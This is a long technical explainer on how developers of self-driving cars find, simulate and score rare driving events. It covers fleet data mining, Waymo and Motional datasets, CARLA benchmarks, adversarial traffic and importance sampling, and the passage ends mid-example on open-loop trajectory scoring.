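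Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, need a different kind of test. CODA-LM, released in 2024, provides one based on CODA's images. The model must describe the whole scene, describe one marked object and suggest how to drive, and a language model grades its answers against reference texts. These grades can show whether a model recognizes that a fallen barrier blocks the lane, which AR cannot, but they are not comparable with a detector's AR. In the marked-object task, a good answer does not show that the model would have found the object without the marking.

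Vision-language models can also select images for training other systems. In *VLM-C4L*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) used one to search CODA for images with poor visibility, and found 1,202 with glare or other light pollution and 2,509 with fog. They split these into training and test sets, then trained two conventional detectors on the training images mixed with about 10,000 ordinary Waymo images, which were added to keep the detectors from getting worse in normal traffic. They report AP and AR in glare and fog close to those in normal conditions.

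This is a large improvement on the detectors of 2022, but the test was narrower. The training and test images came from the same search, so Hu and colleagues tested the detectors in conditions they had been trained on. The result suggests that a few thousand well-chosen examples can correct a weakness that developers already know about. It is harder to improve detection of the many kinds of unexpected object for which developers have few pictures or none.

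## How are rare events such as aggressive cut-ins found in recordings of ordinary driving?

An aggressive cut-in is unusual because of how positions and speeds change over a few seconds. A single image of one may show only an ordinary car a short distance ahead, so CODA's filter would probably have discarded it. To find events like this, developers search large stores of driving recordings, a process they call mining.

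### Rules on tracked motion

The simplest search applies a written rule to tracks. A track records one road user's position and speed over time. Perception software makes it by detecting the road user in each frame and linking the detections. With tracks and a lane map, a developer can list every moment when another vehicle moved into the ego vehicle's lane, then keep those that were dangerous by some measure.

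One such measure is the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to touch if neither changed speed:

time to collision = gap / (ego speed − other vehicle's speed)

Another is the headway, the time the ego vehicle needs to cover the gap:

headway = gap / ego speed

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when a car doing 20 m/s moves into its lane 12 metres ahead. The gap closes at 5 m/s, so the time to collision is 12/5 = 2.4 seconds. The headway is 12/25 = 0.48 seconds. A rule that flags lane changes with a time to collision below 3 seconds would find this cut-in.

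Now suppose the other car is doing 26 m/s, so it is pulling away. The gap is still 12 metres and the headway 0.48 seconds. The formula gives −12 seconds, meaning the vehicles will not touch at these speeds, so the rule misses the event. The event is still dangerous because the other car might brake for a queue ahead. If it brakes at 6 m/s² and the ego vehicle can brake equally hard, the ego vehicle has to start braking within about 0.65 seconds to avoid a crash, and few human drivers react that fast.

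A developer could add a rule for short headways, but in dense traffic people often change lanes into small gaps and nothing happens. A loose threshold returns many of these harmless lane changes, and a strict one misses real events. Searching for hard braking by the ego vehicle would avoid the choice between the two measures, but it would miss cut-ins where the driver slowed down gently in anticipation or never reacted.

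Every such rule also depends on accurate tracks. If the software fails to detect a motorcycle, or treats it as a new road user halfway through its lane change, the tracks contain no cut-in to find. Developers can reduce these errors by processing recordings after the drive, when the software can also use later frames. Huang and colleagues, for example, took the tracks in nuReasoning from an offline system that combines lidar data from many frames. Offline processing still can't recover an object that the software misses in every frame, and the search still misses any kind of event for which nobody wrote a rule.

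### Triggers in customers' cars

A company with millions of cars on the road can't store everything their cameras record, so the cars have to select what to send. In the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), the head of Tesla's AI team, says the fleet provides far more driving data than the company could ever keep.

*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a patent, gives the most detailed public description of how this selection could work. It describes "trigger classifiers", small models that each search for one kind of thing, such as a loose tyre on the road. Tesla filed the application in 2019, and the European Patent Office granted the patent in 2025.

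Developers gather between a hundred and a thousand pictures of tyres and train a classifier on them. The classifier's input is the output of an intermediate layer of the neural network that the car already runs for driving, rather than the camera image itself, so it needs little extra computing power. The company sends the classifier to the cars wirelessly, without changing the driving software. Each car then scores its images and uploads those above a threshold, for which the patent gives 0.5 and 0.7 as examples. Further conditions can limit the uploads, for instance to one every 30 minutes. People discard the pictures without tyres and label the rest, which developers use to retrain the main network. A car might store 50 to 100 classifiers and run 20 to 40 of them at a time.

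This design tolerates false alarms because people can remove them quickly, but misses are harder to correct. Karpathy acknowledges that a classifier trained on so few examples may not recognise an object from an unusual angle. The proposed remedy is for the server to find places where several cars have reported something and have every car nearby upload images, regardless of the score. This could work well for a tyre that lies in the road all afternoon, but it would not help with a cut-in, which is over before a second car arrives. The classifier will probably also miss kinds of objects that the main network has learned to ignore, because the intermediate layers it relies on may carry little information about them.

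A company may not use what it patents, but reports of Karpathy's public talks suggest that Tesla did use triggers widely. An article about a 2021 talk in the newsletter Dynamically Typed jokes about a 222nd trigger, which implies that there were 221. According to the newsletter, Tesla went through seven rounds of running models in cars, examining their errors, adjusting the triggers and retraining, which produced a dataset of one million ten-second videos.

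### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a car runs driving software that does not control it. Liu and Feng describe this as a way to identify rare events by comparing what the human driver does with what the automated system would have done. They cite the US application for Karpathy's patent and say the literature gives no details. The triggers described above can also run while a person is driving, but they respond to what the cameras record rather than to differences between the driver's actions and the software's.

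Tesla has used the term for two different things, which causes some of the confusion. *Sure about that?*, a post on a forum for Tesla owners, describes both. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, had described a car that logs when its software would have acted and compares this with the driver's actions. In a 2019 presentation, Karpathy described a network that predicts whether a car in the next lane is about to cut in. Another program then checks, for example three seconds later, whether the car has done so. This second version compares the prediction with what the other car did, so the actions of the ego vehicle's driver hardly matter.

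Karpathy's version suits cut-ins well because later frames show whether the car moved in, so nobody has to label anything. The same records could also reveal the opposite error, a cut-in the network did not predict, and these cut-ins are the most worth collecting. The check still requires the perception system to track the car throughout.

Musk's version could find the cut-in at 26 m/s that the time-to-collision rule missed. If the driver brakes when the software would have kept its speed, the disagreement marks the event, and nobody has to define a cut-in beforehand. But many disagreements are harmless, since one good driver might overtake a slow truck while another stays behind it. Agreement is also weak evidence that there was no hazard, since the driver and the software may both have missed it.

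How much Tesla relied on either version was unclear for years. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019) reports Musk's statement that the network keeps learning whether or not Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, is switched on. Its writer had been asking experts about this for some time. In 2025 Elluswamy listed three ways of selecting recordings: explicit triggers, small networks for specific scenarios, and constant comparison of the model's predictions with what actually happened. His list confirms the general approach, but none of these accounts gives the size of disagreement needed for an upload or an estimate of how many events the fleet fails to report.

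### From 6.4 million miles to 4,021 segments

To build *WOD-E2E*, Waymo's researchers sorted driving logs into 11 categories. For most categories, they used rules based on labels that Waymo's software had already produced for objects, tracks, maps and predicted motion.

The cut-in category covers oncoming road users who cross the ego vehicle's path and road users in a neighbouring lane who cut across "aggressively". The published criteria don't define "aggressively" by speed, gap or time, so an outside researcher could not repeat the search. Other categories include construction zones, pedestrians, cyclists, special vehicles, and "foreign object debris", which covers animals, large boxes and flooded roads. The largest groups in the finished dataset are intersections, debris and pedestrians, and their sizes reflect the curators' choices as well as what happens on the road.

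The figure of 0.03% comes from a case study of one recent set of logs. It covered 6,391,012 miles, of which the automatic search selected 6,888, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept 30% of the selection:

6,888 / 6,391,012 × 0.30 ≈ 0.032%

This figure is a share of miles, not the frequency of events, and amounts to about 2,070 miles, or one mile in 3,100. If each event occupies a 20-second segment driven at 30 miles per hour, it takes up a sixth of a mile, and the logs contained one event about every 500 miles. At that rate, an American who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter about two a month. The true spacing depends on how Waymo counted the miles, but events this frequent are much more common than the kinds of fatal accident for which even a large fleet has little evidence. A category such as cut-ins also includes many different situations, some far rarer than the category as a whole.

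WOD-E2E gives the frequency of rare events as "less than 0.03%", but the calculation does not support an upper limit because it counts only the events that the search found. If the search missed half of all such events, they would make up 0.06% of the miles.

Some papers give a figure ten times smaller. *MTR-VP* (Keskar, Trivedi and Greer, 2025) quotes Waymo's description of the dataset as giving a frequency of less than 0.003%. The mileage in the case study supports 0.03%, so the smaller figure probably has an extra zero.

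The stated length of the dataset is also puzzling. WOD-E2E has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, or 22.3 hours in total, which is the figure Huang and colleagues list. Its own paper gives about 12 hours. Waymo released only the first 12 seconds of each of the 1,505 test segments and withheld the rest for scoring, but the released footage would still total 19 hours. Even if every segment were 12 seconds long, the total would be 13.4 hours.

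A more serious limit is that the rules rely on labels for objects the software has detected. The WOD-E2E paper rejects some existing scoring methods because they require the positions of all nearby objects, which are hard to obtain for something like a flock of birds. A rule that searches for animals on the road would likewise miss the birds if the software did not detect them. The dataset does contain a clip of a flock of birds, so either the software detected enough of the flock or another kind of search found the clip.

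One category, Spotlight, used another kind of search. The text describes its scenes as manually selected, but according to the table of criteria, researchers used Gemini, Google's family of multimodal models, to search for "certain long-tail objects". Both may be true if people chose scenes from Gemini's results. This kind of search can find objects the detector has no class for, but a person still has to choose which objects to search for.

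### Language models as judges of rarity

The WOD-E2E researchers also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to measure how rare their scenes were. They gave it the front-camera images from the test sets of several driving datasets and asked it to score each scene's rarity from 0 to 100. WOD-E2E scored highest throughout, and its top tenth of scenes averaged about 93.

Using Gemini models both to select scenes and to score them is partly circular. If these models tend to rate a certain kind of object as rare, that object can get into the dataset and then raise the dataset's score. The effect is probably limited, because most categories relied on rules, and human reviewers removed unsuitable scenes. The other datasets consist mainly of ordinary driving, so WOD-E2E very likely does contain more unusual scenes. Scoring with an unrelated model would show how much of the difference in scores depends on Gemini.

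The score is hard to interpret because the instructions defined four tiers of rarity by complexity, risk and "long-tail factors", which vary independently. A busy junction may score highly because it is complicated, even though thousands of cars pass through it every day. Gemini also has no count of how often each event happens on the road, so its scores can only reflect its training data, where accidents and escaped animals may be over-represented because people like to film and share them. WOD-E2E reports no check of the scores against real frequencies. Waymo could run one by choosing events whose frequency it knows from its own logs and seeing whether the rarer ones score higher.

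Huang and colleagues give a language model a larger role in nuReasoning, using its score to choose which clips people examine. They started with logs that Motional's engineers had already filtered, and cut these into 30-second clips. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro one front-camera image per second of each clip and asked it to describe the scene, judge whether anything unusual had changed the ego vehicle's behaviour, and choose one or more of 14 scenario types. One type, "abnormal vehicle behavior", covers cut-ins, swerving, harsh braking and driving the wrong way.

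On the guide's scale from 1 to 10, a cut-in should score no more than 4 if the ego vehicle does not respond, 5 or 6 if the ego vehicle has to slow down or leave more room, and 7 or 8 if it has to brake hard or make an evasive lane change. Scores of 9 and 10 are for extremely rare events such as an imminent collision.

Clips scoring 5 or more went to human experts, who confirmed 81.72% of them as long-tail events. The finished dataset has 20,000 clips, a large share of which show work zones. About 81% score 5 or 6, and only 0.4%, or about 80 clips, score 9 or 10. A model can therefore do well on the dataset as a whole while failing in nearly all of the most dangerous scenes.

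The evaluator's input makes some events hard to judge. In the first cut-in above, the gap shrinks by 5 metres between consecutive images, and the whole manoeuvre may fit into three or four images. A brief swerve could fall between two of them. The model has to infer from the images whether the ego vehicle braked, although the vehicle's records contain its speed. It also receives no images from the side or rear cameras, so a vehicle approaching fast from behind may not appear.

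The model is instructed to rate how rare a scene is in standard driving datasets, which is different from how rare it is on the road. Rarity in datasets may be the more useful measure for someone who wants to add what existing datasets lack. But if the model gives a dangerous event a low score because it looks ordinary, no expert examines it.

### Choosing routes instead of searching

A research group without a large fleet can look for unusual conditions while recording. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) describe doing this for KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of one thousand nine-second scenarios from south-western Germany. They recorded for two years from late 2023, on routes adjusted to pass many construction zones and intersections. They then selected road closures, accidents and bad weather from the recordings.

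For the other scenarios, they used nuScenes, an older and widely used dataset, to define ordinary driving. They ranked its conditions from most to least common, added up the shares until the total reached about 80%, and treated the rest as the long tail. For example, about 88% of nuScenes scenarios are in daytime, so night driving counts as long-tail data. Driving straight and making normal turns account for about 90% of manoeuvres, so overtaking counts too. They also included overtaking and lane changes at more than 100 km/h, since the highest speed in nuScenes is about 60 km/h.

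Others can easily apply this rule, and it doesn't rely on a model's estimate of what is rare. However, it identifies what is missing from nuScenes, which can include ordinary driving, such as driving at night or overtaking at 100 km/h on a German motorway. A model trained on nuScenes may well handle both poorly, which fits Schmidt and colleagues' definition of a corner case as something improbable under the training data. But both are routine for a model trained on German motorways.

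Some of the scenarios are not rare events. Wagner and colleagues deliberately included normal driving at intersections, where several manoeuvres are possible, to test whether models follow instructions. Route planning can take a driver to a construction site, but it helps little with finding cut-ins, because they happen only when someone else drives badly.

### Searching from a known failure

Mobileye's tool Meteor starts from a mistake made by the model the company wants to improve, whereas all the searches so far start from an idea of what is unusual or dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe Meteor as an AI agent that does the work of a data analyst.

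Meteor depends on a searchable archive that Mobileye built from millions of hours of driving. A vision-language model wrote a description of about 120 words for each clip and scored its visibility, rarity and complexity. The archive also stores embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar images or clips. An engineer or the agent can search by text, similarity or properties such as "night" and "rarity > 6".

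The agent examines each failure of the current model on its training data and proposes a cause. In one example, it proposed that the model gave too little weight to pedestrians whose legs or head were hidden. The agent turned this hypothesis into several queries, including "Torso visible, no legs" and "Feet hidden by car hood". It then ranks the search results, chooses the most informative and runs the driving model on them. If the error on these scenes is significantly higher than the average error, the agent accepts the hypothesis and adds the scenes to the training data. Mobileye also gives an example in which the model overlooked small, low obstacles that blend into the road.

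This search is more focused than one for any rare event. Starting from a single failed detection, it can find hundreds of related scenes, and it can reveal a weakness that engineers had not thought to look for.

The test for accepting a hypothesis seems too easy to pass, though. Half-hidden pedestrians are harder to detect than visible ones for almost any model, so the error on them will usually be above average, whatever caused the original failure. A better test would compare them with pedestrians whose legs are visible, at the same distance and in the same light. Selecting the "most informative" scenes first could also bias the result. If those are the scenes on which the model does badly, a high error is almost certain. Mobileye's two accounts don't define "most informative" or report how many hypotheses the test rejects.

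The search starts from failures on the training set, so an event that never occurs there cannot trigger a search. A failure is also detected only if the training labels are correct. If the labelling software and the driving model both miss a piece of debris, no failure is recorded. The agent can find later examples only if the archive's descriptions or embeddings capture the relevant detail. A description of a crowded street may leave out a pedestrian whose feet are behind a car. Mobileye generates artificial scenes when there are too few real ones, but only after the agent has identified the problem.

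### Precision and recall of a search

Precision and recall apply to searches as well as detectors, with events counted instead of pixels. Developers can measure precision by reviewing the search results, which they usually do anyway. To measure recall, they also need to know what is in the recordings that the search rejected.

Published figures are nearly always for precision, which was 30% for the automatic part of Waymo's search and 81.72% for nuReasoning's. The higher figure does not make the second search better, because the two teams defined long-tail events differently, and a cautious search that returns only obvious cases will have high precision while missing most of the rest. Huang and colleagues could probably have raised their precision by sending experts only clips with a score of 7 or more, but they would have lost about four-fifths of the dataset.

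A rough calculation shows that recall could vary widely at the same reported precision of 81.72%. To confirm 20,000 clips at that rate, experts must have examined about 24,500. Gemini scored more than 100,000, so at least 75,000 were rejected without expert review. If 5% of those were long-tail events, the search missed 3,750 and its recall was 84%. If 20% were, it missed 15,000 and its recall was 57%.

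Engineers filtered the driving logs before Gemini received any clips. Motional says the dataset came from 10,000 hours of human driving, but 100,000 clips of 30 seconds make only 833 hours. If the 10,000 hours refer to the unfiltered logs, the filter removed around nine-tenths of the driving. Huang and colleagues' explanation of their selection does not describe how the filter worked.

Developers can estimate recall by reviewing a random sample of what the search rejected. Suppose Waymo's reviewers watched 10,000 of the rejected miles from the case study and found no long-tail events. By the rule of three, and treating the miles as independent, they could be 95% confident that such events made up no more than 3/10,000 of the rejected driving, or about 1,900 miles. Since the search had found about 2,070 miles, its recall would be at least 52%. Even this modest assurance would require 333 hours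 of video, at an average driving speed of 30 miles per hour. A large company could review that much, but it would learn almost nothing from the sample about any one kind of event, such as cut-ins by motorcycles at night.

Testers can also compare search methods, for example embeddings from different models, on a shared set of images in which rare objects are already labeled. *SearchAD* (2026) combines 423,798 images from eleven driving datasets into such a benchmark. A query can be an image or text, and the aim is to find every image that shows the same category of object, not one particular object. The labels let testers count how many rare objects a search missed.

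Such a collection of images cannot test a search for cut-ins, because that search requires video or tracks. Developers could instead stage cut-ins on a test track or simulate them, hide them among ordinary recordings, and count how many the search returns. Including some at 26 m/s as well as some at 20 would reveal the gap in a time-to-collision rule. But this method measures recall only for the kinds of event the developers thought to include.

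## How are rare events simulated when recordings are too few?

A search can only find events that have been recorded, and each recording shows what one vehicle did on one occasion. In a simulator, developers can create a cut-in that no fleet has encountered, repeat it a thousand times with slightly different gaps, and let the ego vehicle crash. Most of these tests are closed-loop, meaning that the ego vehicle's actions affect what happens next. Developers must decide how the other road users move, what the sensors receive and how often each event occurs, and they can get any of these wrong.

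### Hand-written scenarios

The simplest way to simulate a rare event is to script it, for example by having a pedestrian step into the road when the test car is 30 metres away. Academic researchers mostly do this in CARLA, an open-source simulator with virtual towns, weather and sensors. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, 2024) introduced a widely used CARLA test for end-to-end models. It has 220 routes, five for each of 44 kinds of scenario, and they cover 23 weather conditions and 12 towns, according to *BLUE* (2026). Each route is about 150 metres long and contains one hazard, so testers can easily tell what caused a failure.

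*PlanT 2.0* (2025) contrasts this balanced mix with CARLA's official validation routes, which average 12.4 km and don't give each scenario equal weight. The balance helps developers find weaknesses, but it removes any information about how often each event happens in real traffic, because an ambulance that needs to pass counts as much as a car door opening into the lane.

The main result is the driving score, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. Testers also report a success rate, the percentage of routes with a perfect score. The two can differ widely. *CLEAR* (2026) lists a driving score of 59.9 but a success rate of 30% for TCP-traj, an older model.

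*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) calls Bench2Drive a "training" benchmark because it tests models in towns where they have already trained. The models have usually trained on the same kinds of scenario too, so a high score may partly reflect memorization.

*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) treats 11 kinds of Bench2Drive scenario as long-tail, including construction zones, jaywalking pedestrians and blocked intersections. On the 80 routes with these scenarios, the paper's model, also called SteerVLA, had a driving score of 91.91, compared with 83.87 for SimLingo, an earlier model. On all 220 routes, the scores were 90.71 and 85.94. If the averages come from the same runs, SteerVLA scored about 90.0 on the other 140 routes, so the supposedly rare scenarios were slightly easier for it than the rest.

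Just over half of SteerVLA's gain on the subset came from construction zones, where it scored 96.50 and SimLingo scored 62.66. It did worse than SimLingo with jaywalking pedestrians, scoring 95 compared with 100. Each kind of event has only five or ten routes, so one failure can change its average by as much as 20 points. The simulation paused traffic while SteerVLA computed each decision, which took 2.51 seconds. A real car at 50 km/h would travel 35 metres in that time.

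To separate memory from skill, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, built 100 pairs of CARLA routes. One route in each pair contains a standard scenario. The other has the same location and traffic but changes one thing, for instance by replacing a pedestrian with an animal. They tested seven learned planners, and the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the familiar routes. These are the results for the four strongest and for a rule-based expert that Gerstenecker and colleagues extended to handle the new scenarios:

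| Planner | Success rate, familiar routes | Success rate, changed routes |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| PlanT | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The expert's results show that nearly all the changed routes are solvable. PlanT receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so poor vision cannot explain its drop in score. In one scenario, it drove past every construction site when traffic cones were present. When the testers removed the cones and left only the large warning sign, its score dropped from 100 to 0. PlanT had apparently learned to steer around cones rather than around any object blocking the lane.

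All four planners also failed when a wall, usually printed with a picture of a road, blocked their way. They performed much better when they only had to slow down for something unfamiliar. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles, and HiP-AD tended to mistake animals with visible, human-like legs for pedestrians.

### Road users who follow written instructions

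*Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives simulated people and drivers instructions in ordinary language instead of a fixed script. Its test, SemanticPlan, starts from real scenes in nuPlan, a collection of recorded traffic with its own simulator, and adds characters such as a child running after a ball or a courier crossing with a package.

Every two seconds, a vision-language model receives a simulated character's role, a description and picture of its surroundings, and the result of its last action. It outputs a direction, a speed and sometimes an action, such as picking up an object. A second model, trained on recorded pedestrian paths, turns this output into smooth movement. For vehicles, the vision-language model selects only the manoeuvre, and the simulator's route planner carries it out. When Gu and colleagues used the language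 model to generate the vehicles' paths directly, the score for avoiding collisions fell from 0.905 to 0.285.

To build SemanticPlan, annotators listed about 80 kinds of event from their own driving experience, then removed those that depend mainly on appearance, such as snow-covered roads, potholes and small debris. More than 50 kinds remained, including a deer darting across the road, and these gave over 230 scenarios. The planners receive the positions of objects instead of camera images, so SemanticPlan does not test perception.

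In the collision-focused part of the test, a planner's score combines progress and safety, and it falls to zero for any run in which the planner is at fault for a crash. The best planner, PDM Hybrid, scored 0.651 out of 1. Diffusion Planner made the most progress but scored only 0.373, lower than a simple rule for following the car ahead (0.409).

The collision part is less interactive than the method allows because, to save computing time, Gu and colleagues generate each character's movements three times in advance and replay them for every planner. A child who runs into the road will therefore do so at the preset time, even if the ego vehicle has already stopped. In the other part, which covers decisions such as whether to honk, the characters respond during the test. With the same simple planner, that part took 15.1 hours to run, compared with 1.5 hours for the collision part.

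### Searching for behaviour that causes a crash

Annotators can list only events they have seen or can imagine. To find others, testers can let an algorithm control the surrounding traffic and reward it when the ego vehicle crashes. Feng, Sun and colleagues did this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), using reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. The network controlled the eight vehicles closest to the ego vehicle and received 20 points for a crash and none otherwise.

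Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because crashes were so rare that the network received almost no useful signal. Feng and colleagues then discarded the 99.3% of moments when no crash was close and trained only on the rest. With this method, which they call dense reinforcement learning, the network learned to cause crashes.

A network rewarded only for crashes may learn to ram the ego vehicle from the side, which no planner could prevent. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (Hao, Cui and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines the search with knowledge of how people normally drive, to keep the scenarios realistic. Testers could also check that each scenario is solvable by running an expert planner through it, as Gerstenecker and colleagues do with their new scenarios. If the expert planner crashes too, a crash by the planner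 under test is only weak evidence against it.

### Generated video

Testers need realistic images to find out whether a camera misses a grey box on wet asphalt at night. A search over the movements of other vehicles will not reveal this kind of failure. Some developers now produce such images with generative AI, including world models, which learn from video to predict how a scene will continue.

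Mobileye describes one such tool, Genario, which takes a weakness that the company's search tool, Meteor, has found and recreates it as an artificial but photo-realistic scene. Genario then varies the obstacle's shape, size and position, the road layout, the light and the weather. Mobileye presents these scenes as an addition to real recordings, not a replacement.

This could fill part of the gap that SemanticPlan leaves. However, a generator that learns from driving recordings will also have few examples of rare events. It may produce a convincing image of a metal sheet but get the reflections wrong, or show it sliding unrealistically when a tyre hits it. A detector trained on such images might also learn their flaws, as with pasted objects. Developers could check this by training one detector with the generated scenes and another without them, then testing both on real examples held out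 from training. Mobileye's announcement includes no such comparison and no measurements of realism. A closed-loop test is harder still, because the generated scene must also respond correctly when the ego vehicle steers or brakes.

### How importance sampling recovers the natural frequency

All four methods make rare events common, so the crash rate in these tests is far higher than the rate on the road. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues point out that showing a system can fail is trivial in a setting as varied as city driving. They consider it more important to know how often it fails and which failures are most likely.

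Testers can estimate this through importance sampling, which corrects for the difference between the test and ordinary driving. Let P(x) be the natural probability of a run x, and q(x) its probability in the test. Each run then has the weight

w(x) = P(x) / q(x)

and the estimated natural crash rate over n runs is

(1/n) × (sum of the weights of the runs that ended in a crash)

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* derives this estimate for self-driving cars. The estimate works because a run that the test makes a hundred times more common counts a hundredth as much, so the two changes cancel on average, as long as the test gives every possible crash some chance of occurring.

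Suppose that an event has a natural probability of 1 in 10,000 per run, and testers make it appear in 10% of runs. Each run with the event has a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. If 20 of 1,000 runs end in a crash, all of them with the event, the estimate is

20 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.00002

or 2 crashes in 100,000 runs. We can check this in another way. The event appeared in about 100 runs and led to a crash in a fifth of them, and a fifth of 1 in 10,000 is again 2 in 100,000. At the natural frequency, the testers would have needed about a million runs to see 20 crashes.

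### Where the estimate breaks down

The natural probability in this example is usually estimated from recordings that contain few such events. If the figure of 1 in 10,000 came from three events in 30,000 recorded runs, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 in 48,000 to 1 in 3,400. The estimated crash rate could then be anywhere from 0.4 to 5.8 in 100,000, even with a perfect simulator. More simulation would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the recordings. Sinha and colleagues assume that the natural distribution is known, and warn that a wrong one could make people overconfident in a system.

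A few runs with large weights can also dominate the result. In the example, each run without the event has a weight of 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. If one of those runs had crashed, it would have added 111 crashes per 100,000 to the estimate, more than fifty times as much as the other twenty crashes together.

Discarding that crash as an outlier would be wrong, because it may be a sign of a danger that the testers overlooked. Suppose runs without the event crash once in 10,000 times, so that the true total is about 12 in 100,000. There is a 91% chance that none of the 900 or so runs without the event would crash, and the estimate would then stay near 2 in 100,000. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions of the test, but most individual tests would give about a sixth of the true rate.

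The problem grows with longer runs and more vehicles, because the weight of a run is the product of many ratios. If the test doubles or halves the probability of each of 20 successive decisions, the weights can range from about one millionth to one million. Liu and Feng note that this can make importance sampling severely inefficient in complex scenarios.

### Learning which crashes to simulate

Feng and colleagues designed the main part of their study to control these weights. Almost all the time, their background vehicles drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous. Unlike the network that searched for crashes, this one receives a penalty for each crash, and the penalty grows with the crash's weight. It therefore learns to base the estimate on many crashes with small weights instead of a few with large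 ones.

In the first test, a driving model drove 400-metre stretches of a simulated two-lane highway. It crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million runs in natural traffic and in 3.21 of every thousand in the trained environment, about 20,000 times as often. Estimating the natural crash rate to within 30% took 190 million runs in natural traffic but an average of 91,000 in the trained environment, about 2,100 times fewer. The number of runs fell by less than the crash rate rose because the weights were still unequal. With equal weights, about 9,000 runs would have been enough. At a simulated German roundabout, the estimate again took over 2,000 times fewer runs in the trained environment.

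In another experiment, the network trained on data from its own changing behaviour instead of a fixed way of driving. The number of simulated crashes rose, but the weighted estimate of the natural crash rate was too low.

Neural bridge sampling, which Sinha and colleagues published in 2020, starts with simulated runs under natural conditions and shifts the sample in stages towards runs that come closer to failing. A run counts as a failure if its safety score is below a chosen threshold. The method estimates how much rarer each stage is than the one before, then multiplies these ratios to estimate the probability of failure. For example, if each of five stages is one-tenth as likely as the one before, the probability is one in 100,000. The estimates are more accurate when neighbouring stages overlap, so a neural network reshapes each stage to resemble the next.

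In the driving experiment, two models played a simple racing game. Their average scores were almost the same, 903 and 899, but their rates of very poor runs differed, at about 25 and 9.5 per million. With the same number of simulations as neural bridge sampling, ordinary random sampling could not reliably distinguish the two models, because its typical error was about as large as the rate itself. Neural bridge sampling's errors were much smaller, at 48% and 35% of the rate, but its estimates were still rough, even leaving aside any systematic bias. More elaborate methods don't always improve on random sampling. In another task, with a toy car on a hill, two staged methods simpler than neural bridge sampling did worse than random sampling.

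In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) select test cases from a very large study of everyday driving. They try to keep the selection representative while also covering high-risk corner cases. Using real driving avoids having to invent how people behave, but it limits the test cases to events in the study.

### How realistic are the simulated traffic and failures?

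The accuracy of a weighted estimate depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* compares simulated human traffic with the record of one real roundabout. The simulation had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km and the roundabout had 1.21, with similar crash types and severity. This is good evidence that the simulation reproduces human traffic at that roundabout, but weaker evidence that it shows how drivers would respond to a self-driving car that brakes or hesitates in ways people don't.

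*DriveE2E* (2025) uses the CARLA simulator to rebuild 800 traffic scenarios recorded at 15 intersections. The other road users repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the car being tested, so the test may include crashes that an attentive driver in the other vehicle would have avoided.

The characters in SemanticPlan behave more flexibly, but their realism is mixed. In checks on ten kinds of scenario, they followed their instructions 88.9% of the time. Their acceleration was close to that of recorded pedestrians, but they moved about twice as fast, at 2.04 metres per second compared with 0.97. Part of the difference may be deliberate, since many scenarios involve people running. The deer's realism is more doubtful, because Gu and colleagues describe controls only for people and vehicles, and the controls for people allow at most 4 metres per second, far slower than a fleeing deer.

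Even if the traffic is realistic, a planner may fail for reasons that exist only in the simulator. For example, PlanT probably depends on cones because CARLA has little variety in its construction sites. A planner trained on thousands of real sites might not have this problem. Gerstenecker and colleagues consider robustness in CARLA a necessary first step, but they do not claim that their results transfer directly to real roads. Gao and colleagues also tested SteerVLA on real recordings, but the test was open-loop and used different underlying models, so it cannot show whether the failures in CARLA would recur outside the simulator.

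Feng and colleagues came closer to real driving by putting a real car on two test tracks and surrounding it with virtual traffic. Mcity, the centre that runs one of the tracks, said in *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) that the approach can reduce the required test miles by 99.99%. That would be a 10,000-fold reduction, compared with about 2,000-fold in the highway and roundabout simulations. The car had real brakes, steering and delays but only virtual vehicles to avoid, so the trials probably tested its planner much more thoroughly than its perception.

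Developers could restage a random selection of simulated failures on a track, using soft dummy vehicles and pedestrians, to see whether they recur. They would also need to restage scenarios that the system passed in simulation, because real failures that the simulator misses are more dangerous than false alarms.

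## How is driving scored when a rare scene has more than one right answer?

A closed-loop simulator can show whether a plan ends in a crash, but producing realistic camera images for thousands of rare scenes takes so much computing that Waymo made *WOD-E2E* an open-loop test. Testers therefore have to score plans that nobody drove. If a box lies in the lane, one good driver may brake and another may steer around it, but the recording shows only one of these responses.

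### Distance from one recorded path

The usual open-loop score is the average displacement error (ADE). A planner outputs the positions the vehicle should reach at fixed times over the next few seconds. Testers measure how far each one is from the recorded vehicle's position at the same time, and take the mean of these distances d:

ADE = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n) / n

Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and a box lies 45 metres ahead. The recorded driver kept this speed and moved 2 metres to the left to pass the box. One planner brakes at 3 m/s² and stops after 37.5 metres, short of the box. Another continues straight ahead at the same speed and hits the box after three seconds.

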